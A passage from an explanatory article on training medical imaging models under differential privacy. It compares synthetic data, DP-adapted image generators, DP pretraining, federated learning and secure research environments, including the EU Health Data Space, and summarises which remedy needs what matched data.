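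This remedy costs little and requires the hospital to reveal only its schema. It is still untested on hospital records, and the columns in the three surveys were all categories, not measurements. It also shifts the privacy concern to the language model, which learned from web text that can contain personal information. Hod and colleagues recommend testing how much of a dataset the model has memorized, and they chose surveys published after some of the models had finished training. They also warn that a model's stereotypes could end up in the invented records and survive fine-tuning.

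The most private substitute for public photographs is a set of images generated by random processes. These show no people or objects, so pretraining on them exposes nobody's data. Bao and Bindschaedler list a method that pretrains on such images and reached 72.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with the 56.8% that De and colleagues reached from scratch and the 94.7% they reached with ImageNet pretraining. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs, so it is unclear how much of this result would carry over to scans.

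### Adapting an image generator

A hospital can also adapt a public image generator to its own scans with DP, then publish realistic artificial scans. Computing something from a DP model does not weaken the model's privacy guarantee, so other developers can use the artificial scans without consuming any more of the patients' privacy budget.

Generators are large, and the noise added for differential privacy (DP) can ruin them. Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, has about a billion weights. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that even LoRA, applied to all of its attention layers, made it collapse under DP. Their method measures the size of each weight matrix's gradient on the private images, adds noise to the measurements, and then trains only the matrices with the largest gradients, where the signal is most likely to exceed the noise. The selection uses 0.17% of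 the privacy budget at ε = 10 and about 13% at ε = 1.

The table compares four generators on OCTMNIST, a set of 109,309 cross-sectional retinal scans in four classes. It shows the Fréchet Inception Distance between artificial and real scans, where lower is better, and the accuracy on real scans of a classifier trained only on artificial ones. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. "After" means after fine-tuning at ε = 10.

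| Generator | Distance before | Distance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 239.3 | 77.9 | 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 263.1 | 80.0 | 25.0% | 42.9% |
| Realistic-v6, specialized for photorealism | 313.5 | 81.7 | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| Prompt2med, specialized for medical images | 128.1 | 99.1 | 25.0% | 43.4% |

Although the medical generator started closest to the real scans, it finished furthest from them, and its classifier did worse than the one based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Gong and colleagues suggest that its medical training images do not match retinal cross-sections well. Similarly, Krones found that extra pretraining on chest CT did not help with chest X-rays. Medical training is therefore weak evidence that a model suits a particular kind of scan.

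Even without privacy noise, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an accuracy of only 50.3% on the retinal scans, so the noise was not the main obstacle. The same method reached 90.2% at ε = 10 on a two-class task with celebrity photographs, which are much closer to the generator's pretraining data. The two tasks have different numbers of classes, but the team attributes the poor medical results mainly to the mismatch and concludes that fine-tuning alone cannot produce good images when the mismatch is large.

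On CIFAR-10, the whole process took about six hours and 26 gigabytes of GPU memory, which many hospitals could manage. The team recommends a privacy level of ε = 10 as a practical balance, but this is at the lenient end of what experts accept. The guarantee also covers only single images. Pathologists cut many small images from one patient's tissue slide, so the protection for that patient could be much weaker.

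### Training on other hospitals' patients

The remaining approach is for an institution with a large archive of closely matched patient data to pretrain with DP, which protects those patients, and publish the weights. In the Aachen experiments, this gave an AUROC about 5 points lower than ordinary X-ray pretraining but still higher than every starting point without patient data at ε ≤ 1. Any number of hospitals can reuse the published weights with no further privacy loss for the first institution's patients.

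Only large archives can do this well, because the noise per weight shrinks in proportion as the number of records grows. The Aachen team used 153,255 X-rays, and Michigan Medicine's archive of 450,000 patients would be a candidate for brain scans. Clinics that see a few hundred cases of a rare disease would have to pool their records.

**Federated learning** lets hospitals train a shared model without moving their records. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own scans for a while and returns only the changes in the weights. The server averages these changes, giving larger hospitals more influence, and starts another round.

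The best-known medical example is *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons can target 33% better than a model trained on public data, and the whole tumour 23% better. Some of that gain comes from having more scans, which no single hospital could have collected.

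Keeping scans in place does not make the model private. Weight changes can reveal training images to whoever receives them, and the finished model can leak like any other. Hospitals can add differential privacy (DP), and how much they then gain from training together depends on where they add the noise. Suppose ten hospitals have 12,000 X-rays each. If they use cryptography so that the server learns only the sum of their changes, they can add noise sized for the combined 120,000 X-rays. By the formula for DP-SGD, the noise per weight is then a tenth of what one hospital would need alone. If the hospitals do not trust that arrangement and each adds enough noise to protect its own changes, the separate noises only partly cancel, and the noise falls by a factor of √10, or about threefold.

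Every site needs computing equipment and staff, and the hospitals have to agree on how to label their scans. If they label them differently, the model trains on inconsistent labels, a form of concept shift, and nobody can look at all the images to find the cause.

In a **secure research environment**, researchers log in to computers that the data holder controls, run their training there, and take out only results that someone has checked. Epic's Cosmos database works similarly, but only for the health systems that contribute to it.

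The European Union is building a public system for access to private health data, the European Health Data Space. The regulation that created it, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, entered into force on 26 March 2025. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available for approved purposes, including scientific research and training algorithms. National bodies will issue permits and may charge fees, and patients can opt out. As adopted, the rules on research use apply from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, including health records, and from 26 March 2031 for some others, such as genetic data. Hospitals do not have to exchange scans across borders in a common format for patient care until March 2031, so researchers who get access earlier may have to work with many formats.

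Researchers may take only non-personal data out of the environment, and a trained model may not qualify. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If a model has memorized some patients' data, exporting its weights could count as exporting that data. Training with DP would give researchers a numerical argument that the weights are safe to release, although the law does not set an acceptable ε.

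### Which remedies still need matched data

The remedies differ in how much well-matched data someone must already have, and in who goes without formal protection.

| Remedy | Matched data needed | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by gradient distance | at least one good candidate | people in the public data, and the private batch used for measuring |
| DP-MixMin | sources that are useful in combination | people in the public data |
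| Surrogate tables | none, if published knowledge covers the columns | people in the language model's training text |
| Images from a formula | none | nobody in pretraining |
| Adapted generators | a large set of private scans, and a generator that can learn them | people in the generator's training images |
| DP pretraining | a large matched archive | its patients, up to the stated ε |
| Federated learning | several matched archives | patients at every site, unless the hospitals add DP |
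| Secure environments | a matched archive with a legal route to it | patients, if the exported model has memorized them |

A hospital that wants a pneumonia detector has good options, because several X-ray collections already exist and a privately pretrained network has worked. A clinic with an unusual kind of scan has fewer, but it could start from photographs or images generated from formulas, accept lower accuracy, and look for other clinics with the same scanner. If it shares labeled cases with them, it has to keep some for testing, because only a test on its own patients can show whether the resulting model works there.
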